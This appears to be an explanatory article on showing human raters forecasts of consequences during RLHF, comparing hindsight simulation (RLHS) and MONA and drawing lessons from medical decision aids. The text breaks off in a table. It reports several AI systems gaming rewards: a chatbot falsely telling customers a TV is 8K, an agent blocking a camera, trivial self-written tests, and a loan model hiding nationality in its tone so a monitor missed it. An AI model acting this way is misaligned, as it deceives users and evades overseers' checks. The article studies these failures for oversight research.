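# Showing predicted consequences to human raters, with lessons from medical decision aids

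## What raters judge and what a preview of consequences adds

A consequence preview is a forecast of what would follow if someone acted on an AI system's output. Raters see it before they rate the output. Developers use these ratings to train AI systems. They pay people to read two replies to the same question and pick the better one, then adjust the system to write more replies of the kind people pick. Without a preview, raters have only the text to judge, and usually someone else finds out later whether the advice in it works.

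The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *rater* is a person whose scores or comparisons of AI outputs are used to train or evaluate a system, and the *judged system* is the AI model that wrote those outputs.

### How ratings become a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and a reply and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like the reply. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to change the language model so that its replies get higher numbers.

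Developers ask raters to compare replies because people find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers increasingly use that check to train the model, and AI judges supply much of the feedback that people used to give. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. Practical advice is hard for a program to check, so it remains well suited to human raters.

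In a typical task, the rater reads a question and two replies, then marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which reply the rater preferred and discard how strongly. The label doesn't record whether either reply is correct.

The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to these choices. The usual rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability of preferring reply A to reply B depend on the difference between their scores:

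$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.69. The penalty is then $-\ln 0.69$ (about 0.37) if the rater picks A and $-\ln 0.31$ (about 1.17) if the rater picks B. Developers adjust the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all their comparisons.

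Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. The formula also works in reverse. If 69 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(69/31)$, again about 0.8. The gap therefore depends only on how the raters split, not on their reasons. If the 69 chose A because they wrongly believed it was safe, the reward model's gap is the same as if they had been right.

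The final step then magnifies the gap. Developers look for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, Liu and colleagues note, the language model may move towards replies that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\tau}$. Take a system that at first writes the two equally often. With a gap of 0.8 and $\tau = 0.5$, it ends up writing A about five times as often as B. With $\tau = 0.1$ the ratio is about 3,000 to 1. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but a 69-to-31 majority among raters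 can still become something close to certainty in the trained system, and a mistake that most raters share grows in the same way. (Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. They depend on the same labels.)

### The guess inside a rating

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two relevant roles that developers might want a rater to play. The rater may extend the designers' judgment, answering each item as the designers would if they had the time, or may supply evidence the designers lack, for example about whether a statement is true or what a community believes. Advice is hard to rate in either role, because nobody can say which of two recommendations is better without some idea of what each would lead to.

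Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build a training method on this point. In many settings, they argue, the usefulness of an output depends on what the user does after reading it and on what happens then. A rater who sees only the text has to predict all that, and the text itself influences the prediction. In slightly simplified form, they contrast two averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[EU(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[EU(s)]$$

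$EU(s)$ is the user's expected benefit, given how they then act, when the facts about the world are $s$. The foresight value averages over $b$, the rater's beliefs about those facts after reading the reply. The hindsight value averages over $P$, which comes from a separate model of the world. A reply can raise the foresight value just by making the rater more optimistic about the facts, but it can't influence $P$ as long as developers keep the reply out of the world model's input.

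*Foresight feedback* is a rating that someone gives before knowing the outcomes, based on their own guess about them. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating that someone gives after seeing real or simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes in their experiments because real ones arrive slowly and letting people suffer bad ones to obtain a label is hard to defend. A *consequence preview* is any forecast of an output's results, simulated or otherwise, that the rater sees before judging. The *forecaster* is the model, simulation, dataset or person that produces the forecast.

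People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a task step by step and stop for approval, also have to guess the consequences of what they approve. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) imagine an agent that proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The traveller sees that it is available and costs less than the others, and approves it. A preview in their scenario adds that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight removes the risk for another $50. The traveller may still take the cheap flight, but now knows the risk. Without the preview, people have to work out the consequences in their heads, which He and Lim regard as demanding and unreliable. Paid raters are poorly placed to do this because they often see only part of the situation, and payment by the item gives them a reason to cut corners, as *Open Problems and Fundamental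 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

Ratings depend partly on how they are collected, and adding a preview changes that. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, suggest thinking of ratings as survey answers, which depend on the wording and the display as well as on what the respondent wants. They tried to change how people express preferences without changing what they want, and one of their methods was to display calculated quantities beside the options. A preview has the same aim, so it should change a rating only because the rater now knows more about the results.

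### The website example

This invented example illustrates the design choices. The owner of a small online shop asks an AI system how to move the shop's website to a new host, the company whose computers run the site. Reply A is to move the site tonight, and reply B is to make a backup and move it on Sunday.

From the text alone, A looks decisive and B looks careful, and the rater may choose whichever quality they find more appealing. To do better, the rater would have to estimate how often such moves go wrong, how much the backup helps and how likely a Sunday start is to run past the weekend. Most raters will never have moved a website. Now suppose a forecaster simulates the consequences of each reply 100 times and the rater sees how many times each outcome occurred.

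| Result in 100 simulated runs | Reply A: move tonight | Reply B: back up, move on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of more than an hour | 8 | 4 |
| Move finished by Monday | 95 | 80 |

By these counts, 4 fewer owners in 100 have a long outage with Reply B than with Reply A, but 15 more miss the Monday deadline. The rater still has to weigh the two harms, but no longer has to guess how often website moves fail. If the harms simply add up, B is better only when a long outage is more than 3.75 times as bad as a late finish (15 divided by 4). A may well be right for a shop with a big sale starting on Monday, while B is probably better for a shop that takes orders around the clock and whose old contract has a month to run.

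Having a hundred runs also matters, because showing the rater one run of each reply, picked independently, would usually hide the difference between the replies and occasionally reverse it. About 88 times in 100, neither run would contain a long outage. About 4 times in 100, the careful reply would fail and the hasty one would go smoothly.

### Why patient decision aids are a useful comparison

Medicine has worked on a similar problem for more than two decades. A patient with a worn knee, choosing between a replacement joint and exercises, cannot tell from a description of the two how each would turn out. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that helps with such a choice by setting out the benefits and harms of each option. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the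 results of medical studies, an aid must at least make the decision explicit, provide evidence-based information about the options, and help people work out how much they care about each feature. The review covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, from heart treatment to cancer screening. There is no body of research of that size on previews for AI raters.

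Decision aids also do not advise people to choose one option over another, according to the IPDAS Collaboration, which develops international standards for them. It defines a good decision as one that fits the patient's informed and considered values. The aid therefore gives the chances of each outcome and leaves the patient to decide how much each outcome matters. It makes sense for a preview to leave that judgment to the rater too. If the table above ended with "so B is better", a rater in a hurry could copy the verdict, and the label would record the forecaster's opinion as the rater's.

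Raters differ from patients using decision aids in important ways. A patient makes one decision about their own body, usually with a clinician to ask, while a rater makes many decisions about strangers' problems and never lives with the results. Raters can also change what they are judging, because training shifts a system towards whatever they reward. A patient who likes a phrase in a leaflet doesn't change the chances that a knee operation will work.

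### Three ways a preview can fail

A preview can make ratings worse than they would have been without it, through misunderstanding, anchoring or manipulation.

Misunderstanding happens when a rater draws the wrong conclusion from a sound forecast. In the website example, "B halves the risk of a long outage" and "B prevents 4 long outages in 100 moves" are both true, but the first may make B's advantage seem much larger. A rater might also read the 8 in the table as eight outages at this one shop.

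Anchoring is the tendency of a number or opinion seen first to pull later judgments towards it. A rater can read the forecast correctly and still rely on it too much. Suppose the shop's email also runs through the old host, and neither Reply A nor the simulation accounts for that. A rater who has not seen the forecast might notice the gap, while one who has just read "95 finished by Monday" may stop looking. Because every rater sees the same forecast, its errors do not average out across raters, and the reward model learns them as if they were a consensus. Designers can instead have raters judge the replies before seeing the forecast. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on AI agents that handle sensitive information, annotators commit to their labels and written reasons before seeing an AI-generated comparison of the two responses, and may revise them afterwards.

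Manipulation starts with the judged system, and nobody has to intend it. If replies that raise false hopes earn better ratings, training makes such replies more common, which worries Liang and colleagues. A preview removes some of the reward for false hope, since a rater who has seen the outage counts has less need of the reply's own assurances. But if the forecaster reads the reply, the reply can manipulate the rater by misleading the forecaster. Suppose Reply A added the sentence "this host's transfer tool has never failed", and the forecaster, itself a language model, took this as fact and cut its count of long outages from 8 to 2. Training would then favour the sentence, true or not. The rater could understand that preview perfectly, give it no more weight than it seemed to deserve, and still choose the wrong reply.

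## Deciding whether raters should see outcomes at all

Not showing raters a preview of outcomes is the surest way to avoid misleading them with one, but two proposals from January 2025 disagree about whether that is wise. Liang and colleagues want raters to see simulated outcomes, because raters who have to guess the outcomes are easy to mislead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) want the overseer to keep guessing, because a system that learns from outcomes may find ways of getting good ones that the overseer would never have approved.

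### How hindsight simulation works

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). The final version of their paper was published in July 2026 in Findings of ACL, a volume from the main computational linguistics conference.

The method starts from what users get out of a conversation once they act on it. In slightly simplified notation, their utility is

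$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is how good step $t$ is for this user, given the state of the world $s_t$ and the user's action $a_t$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $EU$ is the average of $U$ over the ways things could go.

The formulas for foresight and hindsight value in the previous section left out one variable, the user's state of mind $z$ at the end of the conversation. In full they are

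$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[EU(s, z)]$$

What users believe affects what they do, so $z$ appears inside $EU$ in both formulas. In the foresight value, $z$ also appears in the beliefs $b$ about the facts. A false reply can therefore change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none, but a chatbot says that one of the sets is 8K. The customer is 90% sure this is true and buys the set. If a right purchase is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. Had the chatbot told the truth, the customer would have bought nothing, and both values would be 0. A rater would therefore prefer the false reply when judging by foresight and the honest reply when judging by hindsight.

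Liang and colleagues built three test domains: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the marketplace, one round of data collection goes like this:

1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about three products. It can see each product's price and eight features, which the customer has to ask about.
2. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, buys one of the products or none.
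3. A world model simulates the result, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. A judge looks at the conversation and the result, does the same for a second shop's chatbot, and picks the shop with the better service.
5. Developers fine-tune the assistant on these choices.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, served as the customer, the world model and the judge. It produced 10,000 comparisons for training in each domain, plus 1,000 for validation. In the ordinary RLHF condition, the judge chose right after the purchase, without seeing the result. Liang and colleagues call this immediate feedback.

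They also varied how much the judge could see. *Partial hindsight* gives the judge limited information about the outcome, much as a real customer would have, and *oracle hindsight* gives full information. For the website move, partial hindsight might be a report that the site went down for two hours. Oracle hindsight might add the emails lost and what would have happened under the other reply.

### What happened in the simulated marketplace

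Liang and colleagues scored purchases by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the requirement is 8K resolution and the only two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

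The table gives averages for Llama-2-7b, a small model, after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The ratings come from a five-point scale, converted to run from −1 to 1. Both hindsight rows show results for partial hindsight.

| What the judge saw during training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome (immediate feedback) | 0.97 | −0.71 |
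| Outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the average score was −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71 in 100 simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They still gave the service almost the highest possible rating. In one example, a customer asked for the cheapest 8K television, and the chatbot recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it was 8K, though the listing gave no resolution.

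Hindsight training removed most of this, though a utility of 0.18 is only slightly better than buying nothing. With oracle hindsight, ratings aligned with utility. Results also depended on the training algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, produced a utility of −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight. PPO did more harm with the same kind of labels, perhaps because it keeps generating new replies and reinforces those the reward model scores highly.

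The last row of the table is the most encouraging for someone designing a preview. The assistant's own small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but training still ended with positive utility. Liang and colleagues attribute this to independence, meaning that the assistant can't exploit a forecaster's mistakes as long as its reply can't influence them. But marketplace outcomes are also easy to forecast, since even a weak simulator should often be right about whether a listed product has a listed feature. Predicting whether a site move will cause an outage is much harder.

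Training on the marketplace also affected behaviour on other tasks. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44 before fine-tuning, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. The gain is modest, but none of the training data came from those tasks.

### What the study with people tested

Next, 200 people used chatbots based on Llama-3-8b. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF and ten others used one that had hindsight training. They asked about features and prices, bought something or left, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

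| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate here is based on decisions to return the product, which is only one of several meanings of regret. People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers far better. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and their eventual utility for the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47), but they did find one for the hindsight chatbot.

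This is good evidence that labels from raters who see outcomes can produce a more useful assistant, and that people change their ratings when they learn what happened. It is weaker evidence for previews, for two reasons.

First, Llama-3.1-70B made all the training labels, and people only used the finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues did check the model against human judgment. In ten scenarios, 30 people each visited two simulated shops and chose the one they preferred, and the model agreed with the majority every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 tries. The participants also seem to have chosen without seeing outcomes, so the check is little evidence of whether people and models would interpret a forecast in the same way.

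Second, the people who saw outcomes saw true ones. "This television does not have 8K resolution" is enough to judge the reply, but raters shown "Long outage in 8 of 100 runs" have to understand the forecast, believe it and weigh it against the reply, and they can fail at each of these. A preview that showed one simulated result as if it were fact would be more like the study, but raters would then mark down good advice when the simulated result happened to be bad (outcome bias).

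### How far ahead a preview has to look

Any simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error this causes. Take the difference in utility between two assistants, and cut off both sums after step $N$. The difference then changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

This holds because the two rewards can differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ at each missing step, and the discounts on the missing steps, $\gamma^{N+1} + \gamma^{N+2} + \dots$, add up to $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

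With a discount of 0.9 and rewards from −1 to 1, the total discounted rewards of two assistants can differ by at most 20. Stopping at step 0, which Liang and colleagues treat as ordinary RLHF, leaves an error of up to 18. The maximum error falls to about 2.19 at step 20 and about 0.09 at step 50.

A second result applies this to raters' choices. Suppose the rater follows the logistic rule from the previous section, and reply A is truly better by 1 point. With unlimited hindsight, the rater would choose A with probability 0.73. With 20 steps of hindsight, the theorem guarantees only that the probability is between 0.23 and 0.96, so the rater might usually choose the worse reply. With 50 steps, the range is 0.71 to 0.75.

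The number of steps needed depends heavily on the discount. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, 50 steps still leave an error of up to about 120 out of a possible 200. A one-week preview may be enough for a website move, where most of the damage would show up quickly, but it would miss most of what matters in career advice.

The bound also assumes that the simulation is correct. Suppose that at every step it misjudges the average reward by up to 0.1, too high for one reply and too low for the other. These errors can add up to 1.78 over 20 steps and 1.99 over 50. The total possible error falls from 3.97 to 2.08 as the horizon grows, and almost everything left at 50 steps comes from the simulation. Looking further ahead can't remove it. In practice later steps are usually harder to forecast, so at some point a longer preview will do more harm than good. (An error that affects both replies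 equally cancels out, which is one reason to use the same forecaster for both.)

### Human raters and simulated outcomes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which human raters saw simulated outcomes while comparing text replies and developers then trained a model on the raters' labels, although several projects come close.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applies the idea to a chatbot that can either answer immediately or first ask what the user means. In its scheme, annotators see how the conversation continues and prefer the response that leads to the answer they expected. The scheme would work with human annotators, but the experiments used simulated users.

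People have given feedback on simulated events in robotics and games. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a simulator on recordings of people moving safely through a virtual 3D world, then used contractors' feedback on simulated behaviour to teach an agent to collect objects. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for a car-racing game. A person drives for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, then compares pairs of clips from those drives and marks any that are unsafe. In their tests, agents trained on preferences drove better than those trained on other kinds of feedback.

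These two studies show that people can give useful labels for events that never happened. But their raters had a simpler task than raters who are shown a preview. They judged only the clip, where they could see the car leave the road, and didn't have to weigh a forecast against a confident piece of text.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer to testing a display. They showed raters a score for each of two driving routes, computed from the rules of the game, and the raters' choices closely followed the scores. So raters use numbers that appear beside the options, and presumably they would have used incorrect numbers too. The method needs a known formula for how good each route is, which nobody has for practical advice, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

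In the most relevant recent experiment, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file that turns out to contain raw invoice rows. The first group of 20 saw a short description of the action. The second also saw its exact details, and the third saw all of this plus the user's instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth had the same facts as the third, arranged around a statement of what the action would do.

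| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The consequence statement may have helped further, with an adjusted improvement of 7.9 points over the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may have had no effect. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log. The statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either display. These statements also described what an action would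 certainly do, while a preview usually has to give probabilities.

### The case for keeping raters in the dark

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worry about systems that act over several steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward now plus the rewards expected later. MONA removes the later rewards and puts a person's judgment in their place:

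$$\text{ordinary: } \; r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t} r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

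MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. Suppose an AI agent writes a program to detect outages, then moves the shop's website itself, and earns a reward if the program reports no outages. Ordinary training favours a program that misses outages, because this raises the reward for the second step. Under MONA, the agent gets credit for the program only if the overseer thinks it is good.

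Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In the second, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training over a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, but with MONA it didn't. Even after adding a lot of noise to the overseer's foresight, the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

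The third setting matters most for previews. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical figures. A second model that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model made about as many correct decisions as it could without using nationality.

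Next, instead of asking a language model whether the summary looked good, they gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, let that copy decide, and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, with the model learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable answer. In their reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a failure of hindsight feedback and argue that foresight, combined with better ways of checking single steps, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

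An agent trained with MONA may never learn a brilliant move that looks like a blunder, because the overseer won't approve it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against accepting this drawback for the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. That advice is now almost two years old and concerned much weaker agents. Even then, they made an exception for safety properties where a developer can't tolerate disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Their evidence also has the same limitation as the evidence for RLHS. Programs gave the approvals in all three settings, so the experiments didn't test a human overseer's foresight.

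### Which argument applies to which task

MONA and hindsight address different problems. An agent can flatter a user or make a false claim in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent this. Under MONA, an agent still gains by making a human rater expect good results, as happened in the marketplace. Hindsight removes that gain, but it also rewards whatever leads to a good simulated result, including a trick that no rater can see.

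In both experiments with simulated outcomes, the assistant writes something, a second model acts on it, and the result determines the reward. This was harmless in the marketplace because the score included nearly everything the designers cared about. A chatbot that steers a customer towards a suitable television at the lowest price has done its job. In the loan task, the score left out the rule against using nationality, and the model learned to break it. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the assistant could produce a good simulated outcome in a way the designers would object to.

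This is fairly unlikely for a single piece of advice whose results can be checked, such as which product to buy or when to move a website, and the argument for hindsight is stronger there. The argument for foresight is stronger for an agent that carries out a long task, especially if its early steps affect how later ones are measured.

A human rater who sees both the reply and the forecast provides some protection, because the rater can reject a reply that gets good results by bad means. The loan summaries suggest that this protection is weak, since each summary looks reasonable alone and the bias is visible only when two are compared.

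There is also middle ground between showing outcomes and withholding them. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing an approval from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. The third uses a prediction from a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. The fourth and fifth use simulated outcomes, with the overseer acting in the fourth and the AI in the fifth. In the sixth, the agent plays out the task in the real world. A preview based on records of past website moves is closer to the third, because nobody has to play out the agent's own plan. This kind of prediction can still lead to a bad approval. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, expect a high score and bid accordingly, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

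### When a preview is worth its cost

Showing raters a predicted outcome is worth considering only if the value of a reply depends on later events and the forecaster knows more about those events than the raters do. Joke-writing fails the first condition and stock tips fail the second. Showing a predicted outcome for a stock tip would mostly make a guess look like evidence.

The next consideration is the kind of mistake raters make without it. If their errors are independent, developers can simply buy more labels. When each rater picks the better reply with probability $p$, the number of labels needed for a given level of confidence in the majority is roughly proportional to

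$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}$$

If raters' errors are independent, the number of labels needed to identify the better of two responses with a given confidence is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a label is correct. This ratio is 24 at $p = 0.6$ and 5.25 at $p = 0.7$, so a preview that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% makes each label worth between four and five of the old ones. The same ten-point increase helps less when raters are already accurate. If the preview doubles the cost of a label and accuracy starts at 80%, accuracy has to rise to about 86% to break even.

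The approval experiment gives a rough idea of how consequence statements affect rating time and accuracy. Decisions with a statement took twice as long as those with a short description, and overall accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.8%. If these had been independent training labels, each slower label would have been worth about four of the quick ones but would have taken twice as long. But the plain log raised accuracy to 77.5%, which is much of the same gain. Designers should therefore try giving raters the missing facts before building a forecaster.

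If most raters make the same mistake, more labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Previews are most valuable in this situation, and the marketplace is the clearest example. One warning sign is a high rating that drops once people learn what happened. A developer can check for such drops by following up with a small sample of real users before paying for previews on every item.

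Computing time is easier to estimate. Liang and colleagues needed more than two days to generate a full set of labels with their large model, while fine-tuning took one or two days. Forecasting from 100 simulated runs of each reply would take far more computing time than forecasting from a single run, unless the forecaster can use existing records.

Developers cannot yet build previews of some consequences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes harms that build up over months of use, such as the loss of skills or growing emotional dependence. It cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. Such effects are slow to measure and hard to trace to any one behaviour of a model, so a forecaster has little data to learn from. A preview that covers only the first week could be worse than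 none, because it could draw the rater's attention to the quick benefit.

The website advice does well on all these criteria. Most raters have never moved a site, hosting companies have records of failed moves, and the damage usually shows within days. The AI system gives its advice in a single reply, and the shop owner carries out the move. If the system instead moved the site and wrote the program that checks for outages, raters should judge the program itself before anyone runs it.

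## Setting the goal from patient decision aid trials

Once a preview looks worthwhile, its designer has to decide what it should achieve. The most reliable effect of patient decision aids is that people learn the facts about their options. Trials of these aids also measured choices and regret, but neither changing raters' choices nor reducing regret among the people who follow the advice makes a good goal for a preview.

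### What the aids improved

In the 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Dawn Stacey and colleagues pooled trials that compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated topic or nothing.

| Measure | Trials | Effect of the aid | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
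| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 107 | +11.90 points | 10.60 to 13.19 | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 25 | 1.94 times as common | 1.61 to 2.34 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 21 | 1.75 times as common | 1.44 to 2.13 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 58 | −10.02 points | −12.31 to −7.74 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values (0 to 100) | 55 | −7.86 points | −9.69 to −6.02 | High |
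| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 21 | 0.72 times as common | 0.59 to 0.88 | High |
| Decision regret (0 to 100) | 22 | −1.23 points | −3.05 to 0.59 | High |

The interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 0 for a difference in points, or 1 for a ratio, the aid may have had no effect.

Researchers wrote the knowledge test questions from the information in the aid, which gives the aid a built-in advantage. In the review's 2017 edition, which covers 105 trials, Stacey and colleagues report that people answered an average of 57% of questions correctly with usual care and 70% with an aid.

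A person's risk perception counts as accurate if their estimate of the chance of an outcome agrees with the scientific evidence for similar people. In the 2017 edition, 269 in 1,000 people receiving usual care had accurate risk perceptions. Multiplying that figure by the 2024 ratio of 1.94 gives about 522 in 1,000, so nearly half would still have the chances wrong after using an aid.

The values measure is harder to interpret. Most of the trials behind it in the 2017 edition used a scale that counts a person only if they both pass a knowledge threshold and choose in line with their own attitude. Suppose 80% of people choose in line with their attitude, with or without an aid, and the aid raises the share who pass the knowledge threshold from 40% to 70%. If the two are independent, the share who meet both conditions rises from 32% to 56%, a ratio of 1.75, although people's choices fit their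 values no better than before. Something like this may have happened in the trials, because the six that measured the match without considering knowledge found no overall difference between the groups.

Stacey and colleagues deliberately treat feeling informed, which is self-reported, separately from tested knowledge. People usually know whether they have received an aid, and this may influence how informed they say they feel. Preview designers have another reason to separate the two measures, because a persuasive but wrong forecast would also make raters feel well informed.

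The 2024 edition reports that consultations ran only 1.5 minutes longer when clinician and patient used the aid together (interval 0.79 to 2.20, from eight trials). When patients used it beforehand, there was no clear difference in length (2.97 minutes shorter, interval 7.84 shorter to 1.90 longer), but that estimate comes from only 420 people.

The certainty grades come from the GRADE system. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower it to moderate, low or very low when they find problems. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) lists five kinds of problem: weak methods, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results across trials, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, and signs that disappointing results went unpublished. The grade measures how far to trust an estimate,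 regardless of its size. "High" in the regret row means the reviewers are confident that aids make little or no difference to average regret. The values result gets only "moderate" because few of the trials measured it, according to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of the review.

Usual care could be nothing, so these results mostly show that people given relevant facts know more than people given few. They don't show that a decision aid works better than the same facts in a plain list. The approval experiment in the previous section left the same doubt about consequence statements.

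### Why a change in choice is not a success

The aids had no consistent effect on what people chose. For each decision, the 2017 edition gives ratios comparing the share of people who took an option with an aid to the share who took it without one. Where a trial didn't report actual choices, the reviewers used the option people said they preferred.

| Decision | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
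| Have major elective surgery | 18 | 0.86 (0.75 to 1.00) |
| Have a blood test for prostate cancer | 10 | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.98) |
| Have colon cancer screening | 10 | 1.12 (0.95 to 1.31) |
| Have a genetic test for breast cancer risk | 3 | 0.99 (0.71 to 1.38) |
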